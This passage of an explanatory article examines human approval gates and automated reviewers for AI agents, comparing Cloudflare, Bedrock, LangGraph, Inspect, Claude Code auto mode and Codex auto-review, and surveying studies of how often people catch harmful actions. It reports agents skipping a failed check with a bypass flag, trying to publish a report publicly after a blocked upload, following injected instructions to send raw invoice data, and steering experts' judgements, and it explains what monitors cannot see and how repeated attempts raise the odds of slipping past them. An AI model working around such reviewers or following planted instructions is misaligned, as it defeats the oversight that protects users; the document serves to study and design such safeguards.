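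The clerk could also have rejected the $180 refund outright. The harness should then return a reason to the agent, such as "only one lamp is broken in the photos". The agent can use it to propose $90 or to explain the decision to the customer. Holloran warns that an agent without a reason may retry the same call. Inspect returns the reviewer's explanation to the model. For agents that run their own tools, it also ends the test after three rejected responses in a row, which prevents a model from proposing the same call indefinitely.

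By the end, the log contains the agent's proposal of $180, the clerk's change to $90, the approval, both attempts to pay and the provider's single confirmation. The shop should take the clerk's name from the clerk's login, or the log could credit an approval to someone who never saw the refund. The sample code in *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, from Cloudflare, a company that hosts websites and applications, stores who approved an expense and when, but it takes the name from the program that calls the approval function. A shop that copied this code would need to change that.

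### What happens when nobody answers

If the clerk is ill and nobody opens the refund, what happens next depends on the software. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service in the time-off example, supports review in two ways. With user confirmation, the user answers yes or no before Bedrock runs an action. With return of control, Bedrock sends the proposed action to the developer's application, which can let someone edit it before carrying it out.

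| Implementation | What the reviewer can do | What runs the action | If nobody answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloudflare `waitForApproval()` | Approve, or reject with a reason | The developer's workflow | The wait ends at the timeout without an approval, and the developer's code must refuse or escalate |
| Inspect's human approver | Approve, reject or end the run | Inspect, or the agent's own software | The call stays on hold, with no documented timeout |
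| Bedrock user confirmation | Confirm or deny | Bedrock | The session expires and the action does not run |
| Bedrock return of control | Whatever the application offers, including edits | The developer's application | The session expires, but the application still has the proposed action and its code must decide |
| LangGraph `interrupt()` | Whatever the developer offers, including edits | The developer's program | The program waits indefinitely |

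Cloudflare's version suits a queue of refunds best, because the wait happens outside the agent and can last for months without keeping the agent running. The documentation uses a seven-day timeout and shows how to send a reminder after four hours and notify a manager after 24. Developers still have to handle the timeout correctly. In Cloudflare's timeout example, an expired wait returns no approval, and the code raises an error. The basic expense example on the same page omits this check, so if an expired wait returns nothing there too, the code will process an expense that nobody approved.

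Bedrock's user confirmation asks the end user, the person talking to the agent, to approve the action, according to AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*. That works when an employee confirms their own request for time off. In the shop, however, the end user is the customer, who would have a reason to confirm the refund. The shop would need return of control, so that its own application could send the refund to a clerk for review.

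Bedrock's time limits also suit a reviewer who is already present. A developer can set an idle session to expire after one to 90 minutes. When it expires, AWS deletes the conversation data. A person in a chat can usually answer within that time, but a clerk who starts work on Monday cannot approve a request from Sunday evening. With return of control, the application could itself save the proposed refund before the session ends.

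According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, AWS stopped accepting new customers for the version of Bedrock with these features on July 30, 2026, and suggests a newer service called AgentCore. According to AWS's list of releases, a developer using AgentCore can place an agent inside a larger workflow and add a human approval step around it.

Inspect's built-in human approver has no timeout, but this does little harm because the operator is normally watching the test at a terminal. It also gives the operator no way to edit a call. Developers can write their own approvers for reviewers who are elsewhere.

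LangGraph gives developers the most freedom to decide what a reviewer can send back. A developer can define the expected response, such as a yes-or-no answer and a numeric amount, and LangGraph can then reject a reply that does not fit. Otherwise, LangGraph passes the reply on without checking its format. It also waits indefinitely for a reply unless the developer adds a deadline. Waiting keeps the shop's money safe, but the customer gets no answer, and a clerk who finds the request months later may approve it without realising how old it is.

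Whatever software the shop uses, a refund should not go through if the deadline passes without a review, because a gate that approves on expiry only gives the clerk a veto. The harness can remind the clerk after four hours, alert the owner after a day and let the refund request expire after three days. The customer's complaint should then stay open. The harness should also record "expired" separately from "rejected". If it recorded both as refusals, the agent might tell a customer that the shop had turned down a claim nobody had read, and the owner would think the clerk was strict when nobody was reviewing the queue.

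## How well people catch harmful actions, and what helps them

An approval gate shows a clerk every large refund before any money moves, but the clerk may still not notice that a refund is wrong. In several studies from 2026, how often people stopped an AI agent that proposed something harmful ranged from about one time in seven to about three times in four. The differences between the studies give some clues about what helps.

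### One dangerous command per session

The largest of these studies accompanied Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default in Claude Code. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the dangerous command did no damage.

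Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed.

The testers would also have added little as a second check. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked. A tester reviewing everything the classifier passed would have raised the total number of commands caught from 937 to 943.

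Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue may explain the decline, but it can't be the main cause of the misses, because testers who saw the dangerous command early still approved it about 83% of the time. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command appeared at a random point in the session. If it came at a set time, testers who clicked through prompts quickly would have seen more prompts by then, so the late group would have contained more careless people.

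The setting probably affected the results too. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people who know an environment is disposable have less reason to worry about a delete command. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether a few careful people catch nearly all harmful commands or everyone catches a small share.

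Anthropic sells the product and published the comparison to support a change to it. The comparison also leaves out the false-block rate, the share of harmless actions that a reviewer stops, so a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Under manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

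### Why a 97% approval rate is hard to interpret

Claude Code's approval rate, 93% in March 2026, had reached 97% by August. Anthropic believes that many users were clicking through by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a clerk is paying attention. Suppose 20 of the shop's 2,000 weekly refunds are wrong. A clerk who rejects only those 20 approves 99%, while a clerk who rejects 60 at random approves 97% and catches, on average, fewer than one of the wrong ones. To measure attention, the owner needs to know which refunds were wrong and what share of them the clerk rejected.

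The rise from 93% to 97% is ambiguous for the same reason. Users may have become less attentive, or newer models may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

Users respond very differently to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, which is plausible, since someone clicking by reflex would not reject two in five. But a plan also contains far more to disagree with than a single command, and a user may reject one because they would prefer a different approach. The rejection rate therefore doesn't measure how often people catch harmful plans.

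Settings data is easier to interpret, because a person who has turned the prompts off can't be reading them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a program such as Python to run any code, which has nearly the same effect. If those are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

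At least once, 62% of users had used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode and so had no human review.

Wang and colleagues compare this with web browsers, where users click through more than 90% of warnings about insecure connections without reading them. The comparison has a weakness, because many of those warnings concern harmless sites. People who have learned this have some reason to ignore the warnings, but the habit causes harm on the rare occasions when a warning is correct.

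### Reviews that did not happen and prompts that explained nothing

Reports of actual damage help show why review fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing file access, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described a demonstrated attack or a weakness that could lead to one. An agent labelled most of the reports, and the researchers checked its labels by hand.

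User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without prompts, often through a setting called "YOLO mode". In 31, the user saw a prompt that did not explain what the action would do. A few reports involved both.

One user asked Codex to replace a single word in a file. The approval prompt showed a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, made the edit and searched for the result. It also included an option to allow that editing command without asking in future. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. Approving `python3 setup.py` runs whatever code the file contains, but the prompt shows only the routine-looking command.

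Public reports can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because people post about an agent erasing their home directory but seldom about reading a prompt and clicking "no". The reports are better evidence about causes, and they suggest two separate problems. Some users had turned prompts off, and more attention would have helped them if the prompts were readable. It would have done little for users who were shown a command such as `python3 setup.py`, because they needed to see which files the command would change.

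### Letting users write the rules in advance

If people tire of prompts, one alternative is to let them decide once. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. The overreach included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

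Yan divided the participants among three designs. In the first, they approved or denied every action. In the second, a model let some actions run and sent the rest to participants. In the third, participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
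| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the gap with per-action approval remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan had added people to the rules group after random assignment ended, but the gaps were slightly larger without them.

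The "automated review" column also measures people's decisions. The model sent all seven overreach actions to the participant, so every one that ran had a person's approval. This design tests how people decide when a model has removed some of the harmless prompts, not how well a model blocks harm by itself.

The rules failed mainly because participants rarely used them to allow or forbid anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. This was partly because the categories were broad. Spending included both the ride to the airport, which the day's tasks required, and the lounge pass, which was overreach. "Never" would have blocked the ride and "allow" would have let the agent buy the pass, so "ask" was a sensible choice for anyone who could imagine both cases.

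Many participants also wanted to decide case by case from the start. Before writing any rules, they judged two example actions in each category, which gave 140 pairs of answers. In 52 pairs both answers were "ask", and 51 of those led to an "ask" rule. In 66 pairs the two answers differed, and 53 of those led to an "ask" rule. In the other 22 pairs participants answered "allow" twice or "never" twice, but only half of those led to the matching rule.

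Broad categories can't explain why, for private information, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". Both actions in that category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without interfering with the day's tasks. But participants couldn't know what would come up that day, and a permanent ban may have felt like a large commitment based on two examples.

An "ask" rule postpones the decision until a prompt appears. Participants approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions that these rules sent them. In 56 cases, participants had said "never" to the same action before the day began, and they later approved it in 24 of those cases.

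It is less clear why people in the rules group approved so much more than people who saw every action. Those who had written "never" did not see the prompts, which removed some of the strictest people from the count, but this explains only part of the difference. For the lounge pass, 19 of the 31 people prompted in the rules group said yes. If the other four had all seen the prompt and refused, the approval rate would still have been 54%, against 32% among people who approved each action. People who have written rules may assume that anything reaching them has already passed a check, but this is a guess that can't be tested with Yan's data.

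Overreach is also milder than a dangerous command. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which participants approved 98 times out of 109, probably because they welcomed it. Excluding that call lowers the approval rates at the prompt to 32%, 40% and 61% for the three designs but doesn't change their order. Participants made all these choices with no real money or messages at stake.

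People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control. An owner who asks the clerks whether the refund queue is working will therefore probably hear yes, even if they are missing harmful actions.

### Four screens for the same decision

Some approval prompts are reportedly uninformative, so a better screen might help people catch harmful actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of the approval screen. Each version was given to 20 unpaid volunteers, who made 12 decisions apiece, for 960 decisions in all. Half of the proposed actions were harmful.

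In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to an outside auditor. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user permits the tool and has approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. A reviewer can see the harm only if they know the file contains raw invoice rows and remember that the user allowed only totals to be sent.

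| Screen | What it shows | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | Adds the exact arguments of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | Adds the user's original restriction and every earlier step in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Organised evidence | The same facts as the full log, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

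The last screen shows the user's restriction first, word for word. Below that, it shows the exact transfer and a sentence stating that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the log entries that support this sentence. The sentence describes the effect without calling it a violation, so the reviewer still has to decide whether it is one.

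Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Adding the exact arguments accounts for a fall of about 12 percentage points, and adding the restriction and the log together accounts for about 11 more. Organising the same facts accounts for a further 8.3 points, or 7.9 after adjustment, but this effect may be zero, since its 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The effects of the earlier steps are probably uncertain too, because each step compares two groups of 20 people and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

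The study can't separate the effect of showing the user's original restriction from that of showing the log, because both appeared on the same screen. The best evidence that the restriction helps comes from a software monitor that Hossain and colleagues also built to detect such violations. It caught 86% of those that depended on earlier steps, and 38% when they removed the comparison with the user's restriction. A person who couldn't see the restriction would presumably struggle too, since nothing else on the screen shows that sending raw rows to an approved auditor is wrong.

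The organised screen didn't help volunteers catch the most complex violations, which depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 of 30 whether they saw that screen or the full log. A single sentence may be too short to explain how a file passed through three others on its way to the auditor.

Volunteers using the organised screen also rejected more harmless actions, 17 of 120 compared with 10 of 120 on the conventional screen, and took twice as long to decide. If the shop's clerk worked at the volunteers' rates, they would catch about 15 of the week's 20 wrong refunds with the organised screen instead of 9. They would also turn away about 280 correct refunds instead of 165, and reviewing all 2,000 would take 18 hours instead of 9.

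The clerk probably wouldn't match those rates, though, because half the actions the volunteers saw were harmful, while only one in a hundred of the shop's refunds is wrong.

### Whether rarity explains the different catch rates

The three studies gave people very different amounts of harm to find.

| Study | Harmful share of proposals | Share that people stopped | What people were doing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
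| Hossain and colleagues, conventional screen | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | Reviewing proposed actions |
| Yan, approving each action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | Supervising a simulated day |
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 13.6% | A coding task |

Research on visual search gives a reason to suspect that people miss a larger share of harmful actions when such actions are rare. In these experiments, people look for a target among other objects, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a finding by Wolfe and colleagues that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments found the same effect with mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of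 rare targets, and radiologists have missed as many as 30%.

By a rough calculation, an effect of this size could explain most of the gap between the studies of agents. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the odds of finding a target fell from about 13 to 1 to just over 2 to 1, a factor of nearly six. Dividing the odds by the same factor turns the 45.0% catch rate into about 13% and the 59.6% rate into about 21%, compared with the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught. If rarity instead lowered catch rates by 23 percentage points, as it did in the experiment, the two rates would become 22% and 37%, which would leave much of the gap unexplained. Nobody knows which calculation, if either, suits approval prompts.

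Other differences between the studies could also produce the gap. Volunteers in the four-screen study only had to judge proposals, while Anthropic's testers had a coding task that the prompts interrupted. That alone might account for much of the gap, especially since Anthropic describes its planted commands as clearly dangerous, whereas many of the violations in the four-screen study took some thought to recognize. Reading a command is also a different skill from spotting a knife in an image.

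Yan's results don't support the rarity hypothesis, though they barely test it. Overreach made up 7 of the 10 prompts with automated review, compared with 7 of 18 when people approved every action. If a higher share makes people more alert, they should have blocked more with automated review, but they blocked slightly less. However, both shares are high, and the search experiments found their large effect when targets were rare.

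The falling catch rate within Anthropic's sessions doesn't establish that rarity makes people miss dangerous commands either. After 50 harmless prompts in a row, a tester is more tired than at the start and also has more reason to expect the next prompt to be harmless. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to keep session length fixed and vary the number of dangerous commands. Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies vary the share of harmful requests. Until someone does, the idea that rarity makes people miss harmful requests in approval prompts is plausible but rests on evidence from a different task.

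Psychologists also disagree about why people miss rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect as a criterion shift, meaning that people start to demand more evidence before they report a target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and traces most of the misses to wandering attention. In the shop, a clerk whose mind wanders may need shorter sessions, while one who has become too ready to approve may need to see more wrong refunds.

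### Fewer prompts, chosen by risk

Cutting the number of prompts is the most common remedy for approval fatigue, and Anthropic's late-session figure of 5% is the main evidence for it. In Yan's experiment, however, automated review cut the prompts from 18 to 10 without increasing the share of overreach that people blocked. The two results are compatible, since 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Fewer prompts may prevent a decline over a long day without improving people's poor initial performance.

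The effect of removing prompts also depends on which ones are removed. Suppose the shop lets refunds of up to $50 run automatically, which leaves the clerk 200 a week to review, a tenth as many as before. If the agent makes mistakes equally often at every amount, 2 of those 200 will be wrong, which is still one in a hundred. If people miss errors because errors are rare, the clerk's catch rate will not improve much.

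A rule that selects doubtful refunds would help more. The harness could send the clerk every refund where the agent's amount differs from the order record, or where the customer has claimed twice in a month. If 20 of 200 such refunds were wrong, one in ten of the refunds the clerk reviewed would be wrong. Hossain and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which software decides the cases it can and sends a person those with missing evidence, showing on the screen what is missing.

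### Plans, finished work and the agent's own arguments

Anthropic added plan approval to Claude Code because users sometimes ignored repeated prompts, and it finds that users most want to exercise judgement over strategy. Users reject 39% of plans, which fits that view.

However, a plan also gives an agent the most room to persuade. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a randomised trial, run in October 2026, with 50 analysts experienced in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. Each used Claude Code to judge whether an advisory programme for farms was worth continuing. The analysis involved four choices, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A coin flip, which the analysts did not know about, decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

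Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Analysts who had already stated a preference changed their minds in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed and in 6% when it agreed, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. When explaining their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

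Both options in the trial were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the trial does not measure how often people approve harmful actions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) nevertheless connects the trial to human oversight. UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI's position in 86% of cases* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the trial covered one task and the researchers had set the agents to favour an option. An agent in ordinary use may argue less consistently for one side, though it will usually recommend something.

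The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. Mediafax reports that 54% of analysts backed expanding the programme to all farms when the agent favoured it, compared with 36% when it did not, but the trial was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the difference. The researchers think the agent had less influence here because the recommendation depended more on the numerical results and on a threshold set for the programme. If they are right, a fixed standard gives reviewers a basis for their decision other than the agent's argument. In the shop, that standard is the returns policy, and the approval screen could quote the relevant line above the proposed refund.

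The trial also suggests caution about showing the clerk the agent's reasons first. The organised screen in the four-screen study takes the tool, the file and the recipient from a trusted record instead of relying on the agent's description of what it did. A refund screen could do the same with the order, the photos and the payment history. None of these studies compared screens with and without the agent's reasons, so the benefit of leaving them out is an inference.

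Reviewing finished work avoids the difficulty of predicting what a command will do. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps all of an agent's changes in a holding area until the user accepts or discards them. It still asks before sensitive reads, because a password leak can't be undone. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage stayed in the holding area, where the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed fewer interruptions and the agents succeeded as often as before. At the end, the user sees which files changed, which is easier to judge than a script. But users can skim one large review as easily as many small prompts.

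### Planting wrong refunds to test the clerk

In ordinary work, the clerk gets very little feedback after approving a wrong refund. A customer who receives $180 for one broken $90 lamp is unlikely to complain, while a customer whose valid claim the clerk rejects will write in the same day. Nearly all the feedback is therefore about wrongly rejected claims, which encourages the clerk to approve more.

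Planted test cases can supply the missing feedback. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing them to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, though it also produced more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tries a related approach and describes the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn. These results come from visual search, so they are only indirect evidence about approval prompts, but they suggest that two popular ideas, delaying the "Approve" button and adding a second reviewer, may not help.

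Even if planted cases don't make the clerk more careful, they let the owner measure what share of wrong refunds the clerk catches, which approval rates can't show. The owner could add 20 wrong refunds to the week's 2,000, each with a fault the clerk should be able to spot, such as a photo of an intact lamp. The harness must mark them so that approving one pays nobody, just as Anthropic's planted prompts ran no dangerous command. At a minute each, they would take the clerk 20 minutes to review.

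If the clerk catches 3 of the 20, the catch rate is 15%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. After five weeks at the same pace, the owner would have 100 cases and a range of roughly 9% to 24%. That range is narrow enough to compare the clerk with an automated reviewer on the same refunds, provided the owner also counts how many correct refunds each one stops.

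## Letting a second model approve actions

A model could review the shop's refunds at any hour and would not tire by the 2,000th. The quality of its reviews would depend partly on when the harness called it and what it could read. Anthropic and OpenAI made different choices about both in their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex.

### How auto mode judges an action

In Claude Code's auto mode, one check covers what the agent reads and another covers what it does. Suppose a developer asks why a program crashes at start-up, and the agent opens a web page about the error message. The first check, called a probe, scans the text for prompt injection before it reaches the agent. If part of the page looks like an attempt to give the agent orders, the probe adds a warning to distrust the content and return to the user's request. The agent still receives the page, so it may obey the planted text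 despite the warning.

The agent then proposes two commands, one to run the project's existing tests and one to download a repair script from the page and run it. The classifier first applies a fast filter to both, answering only yes (block) or no (allow). Anthropic instructs it to lean towards blocking at this stage. The tests pass the filter and run at once. The filter flags the repair script, so the classifier rereads the same material and reasons in writing before it decides. It should block the script, because the command matches a rule against downloading and running code and the developer asked only for an explanation of the crash.

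Reasoning about every command would be slow and take a lot of computation, while the filter alone would block too many harmless ones. In Anthropic's March figures, the slower reasoning step cut false blocks from 8.5% of actions to 0.4%, though it also released some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. The step adds little computation because the two prompts differ only in their final instruction, so the system can reuse most of its earlier processing. But it never checks actions that pass the filter, so it can't catch dangerous ones the filter misses.

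According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier applies its rules in a fixed order. It checks hard blocks first, and nothing the user says can lift them. The built-in hard block covers sending code or secrets to outside parties. The classifier then checks soft blocks, such as the rules against force-pushes and production deployments. A written exception or a specific request from the user can override a soft block.

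All these rules are written in ordinary prose, so a company can describe its servers as it would to a new engineer. But a developer's exception can cancel a soft block set by the company. An administrator who needs a firm ban has to write a deny rule, which the harness enforces before the action reaches the classifier.

### What Anthropic withholds from the classifier

The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose and the results of its tool calls.

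Removing the agent's prose prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision. An agent about to delete a server might write that the server is certainly its own, and a reviewer who read this might believe it, much as the analysts in the farm trial adopted the agent's arguments. But removing the prose also removes honest explanations, including ones that would make an odd-looking command easier to understand.

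Hostile text reaches an agent mainly through tool results, so Anthropic's classifier doesn't see them. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation" and the agent tries to comply, the classifier doesn't need to see the file to catch the problem, because sending passwords to an unknown address goes beyond the user's request whatever prompted it. Without tool results, however, the classifier can't trace where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", which the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better protection against injection.

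In Anthropic's other tests, adding the agent's prose and the tool results to the classifier's input made it worse at catching overreach, possibly because a longer transcript gives the agent more room to frame its actions favourably. When the classifier saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

The classifier now receives some of the missing context from sources that the agent does not write. Besides the check for uncommitted work, Anthropic now has the classifier check whether a push is going to a public, private or trusted destination. Developers can also attach a note to a tool's result for the classifier to read.

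In the shop, a classifier of this kind would receive a call to refund $32 but not the order record, so the harness would likewise have to supply the order total and the original card. The shop would also have to keep customers' emails out of the user messages, because the classifier treats those messages as a source of authorisation.

Claude Code has a version of this problem when an agent hands part of its work to another agent, called a subagent. The subagent receives the first agent's instruction in place of a user message, so any task it is given looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the handover, while the user's real request is still available to it. It then reviews each of the subagent's actions under the usual rules and checks the subagent's work again at the end. If that last check finds a problem, the first agent still gets the subagent's report, with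 a warning at the top.

Anthropic's description of what the classifier reads applies to requests that Claude Code itself sends. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now reviews actions as part of the same requests that produce the agent's next steps, so the description may not apply to those sessions.

### Codex reviews requests to leave the sandbox

Codex calls its automated reviewer, a second Codex agent, much less often, because actions inside the sandbox run without review. The reviewer checks actions such as reaching a blocked network address, editing a file outside the permitted folders and using a connected app that requires approval.

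*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) explains why OpenAI uses a separate agent to review actions. OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer has no task to finish and only decides whether one action should run.

In the researchers' illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests it received and denied seven. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A person approving requests by hand would have been interrupted 720 times instead of three. This is 240 times as often, in line with the researchers' estimate of roughly 200.

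The snapshot measures interruptions rather than safety. The reviewer approved 99% of requests, but, as with the clerk, an approval rate can't show how many of them should have been refused, or whether any of the 9,280 actions that ran in the sandbox without review damaged project files. A looser sandbox would reduce interruptions further because the agent would have less reason to ask, but the agent could also do more harm without review.

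The Codex reviewer gets more context than Claude Code's classifier. According to OpenAI's documentation from May 2026, it reads a condensed transcript that typically includes the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results, the two things Anthropic removes from its classifier's input. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does.

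If the shop used this design, the reviewer could compare a proposed refund with the order record and notice that the customer paid $32, not $320. It would also read the agent's account of the claim and the customer's email, including any instruction planted there. Under OpenAI's policy, the reviewer should deny actions that follow untrusted instructions against the user's wishes, but this protection depends on the reviewer recognising those instructions. Anthropic's test results support withholding this material from the reviewer, but Anthropic used its own model and its own examples. Codex's reviewer handles a smaller set of requests, and extra context may be more useful to it.

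| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers review | An action that the rules and built-in safe lists leave undecided, such as most shell commands | A request to cross the sandbox boundary or use a tool that needs approval |
| What the reviewer reads | User messages, tool calls, project instructions | User messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results |
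| What the agent gets after a denial | Usually the name of the rule it broke | The reviewer's reasons |
| Limit on denials | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, within one turn |
| What happens at the limit | Claude Code asks the user about further actions; an unattended run continues without the blocked action | Codex ends the turn |

Codex's basic setup seems to have changed little since August. Vaughan (2026), in *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem*, reports that the only fix in an August 5 update introduced safer review defaults for "cyber-capable models". In September, OpenAI still described the same sandbox boundary, offered automatic review as "Approve for me", and still recommended that users start most tasks with a person approving requests. Anthropic, by contrast, now starts interactive terminal sessions in auto mode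 on every plan.

### What happens after a denial

In both products, work usually continues after a denial. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

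An agent that treats a refusal as an ordinary error may look for another way to get the same result. In one incident Anthropic logged, an agent's deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check. Both companies therefore tell the agent to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. The agent may not follow that instruction, so both products also count denials.

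Counting attempts matters because each new one gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a reviewer misses one harmful action in ten and judges each attempt independently. If an agent made three different harmful attempts, at least one would get through 27% of the time. With 20 attempts, this would rise to 88%. These figures are too high because real attempts tend to resemble each other, so the reviewer would probably give similar answers. The risk still grows with each attempt.

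After three denials in a row or 20 in total in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Mistaken blocks alone would seldom reach the limit of 20, since at the rate Anthropic measured in March, that many would take about 5,000 reviewed actions. Codex counts denials only within a turn, the work that follows one user message. Its limit of ten denials in 50 reviews can catch an agent that mixes rejected requests with harmless ones.

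In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run that reached either limit, because there was nobody to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it still refuses the blocked action but lets the run continue. An overnight job can now keep going after a few mistaken blocks, but so can an agent that keeps proposing harmful actions. A team that wants the earlier behaviour could use a hook that receives each denial and have its own software end the run after a set number of them.

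Users of both products can overrule some denials. In Codex, a user can approve a denied action for one retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which takes the approval into account but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Claude Code lists blocked actions and lets the user tell the agent to retry one. To get past a hard block, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

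Both products also distinguish a denial from a review that produced no answer. If Claude Code gets no usable verdict, it does not run the action. Codex tells the agent when a review has timed out and that a timeout alone doesn't mean the action is unsafe. The shop makes the same distinction between "expired" and "rejected" refunds.

### When an earlier remark looks like consent

In most of the missed actions that Anthropic examined for its March account, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

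Suppose a developer's pull request contains nine small commits, or saved steps, several of which only correct typos in earlier ones. The developer tells the agent to "clean up the PR". The agent combines the nine commits into one on the developer's machine and tries to push, or upload, the result. The server rejects the push because its branch still has the nine commits and the two histories no longer match. The agent then proposes a force-push, which replaces the server's version with the agent's. If a colleague has added a fix to the server's branch that the agent hasn't downloaded, the force-push removes it from the branch.

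The classifier correctly finds that a rule blocks force-pushes. It then looks for authorisation and finds "clean up the PR", a request from the right person about the right pull request. Tidying commits that are already on a server often requires a force-push, so the request is some evidence of what the developer wants. But the developer may not know about the colleague's fix, and asking for a tidy history is not the same as agreeing to overwrite someone's work, so the classifier should block the command. In the misses Anthropic describes, the classifier accepts a remark like this as consent without checking whether the remark covers the damage the action could do.

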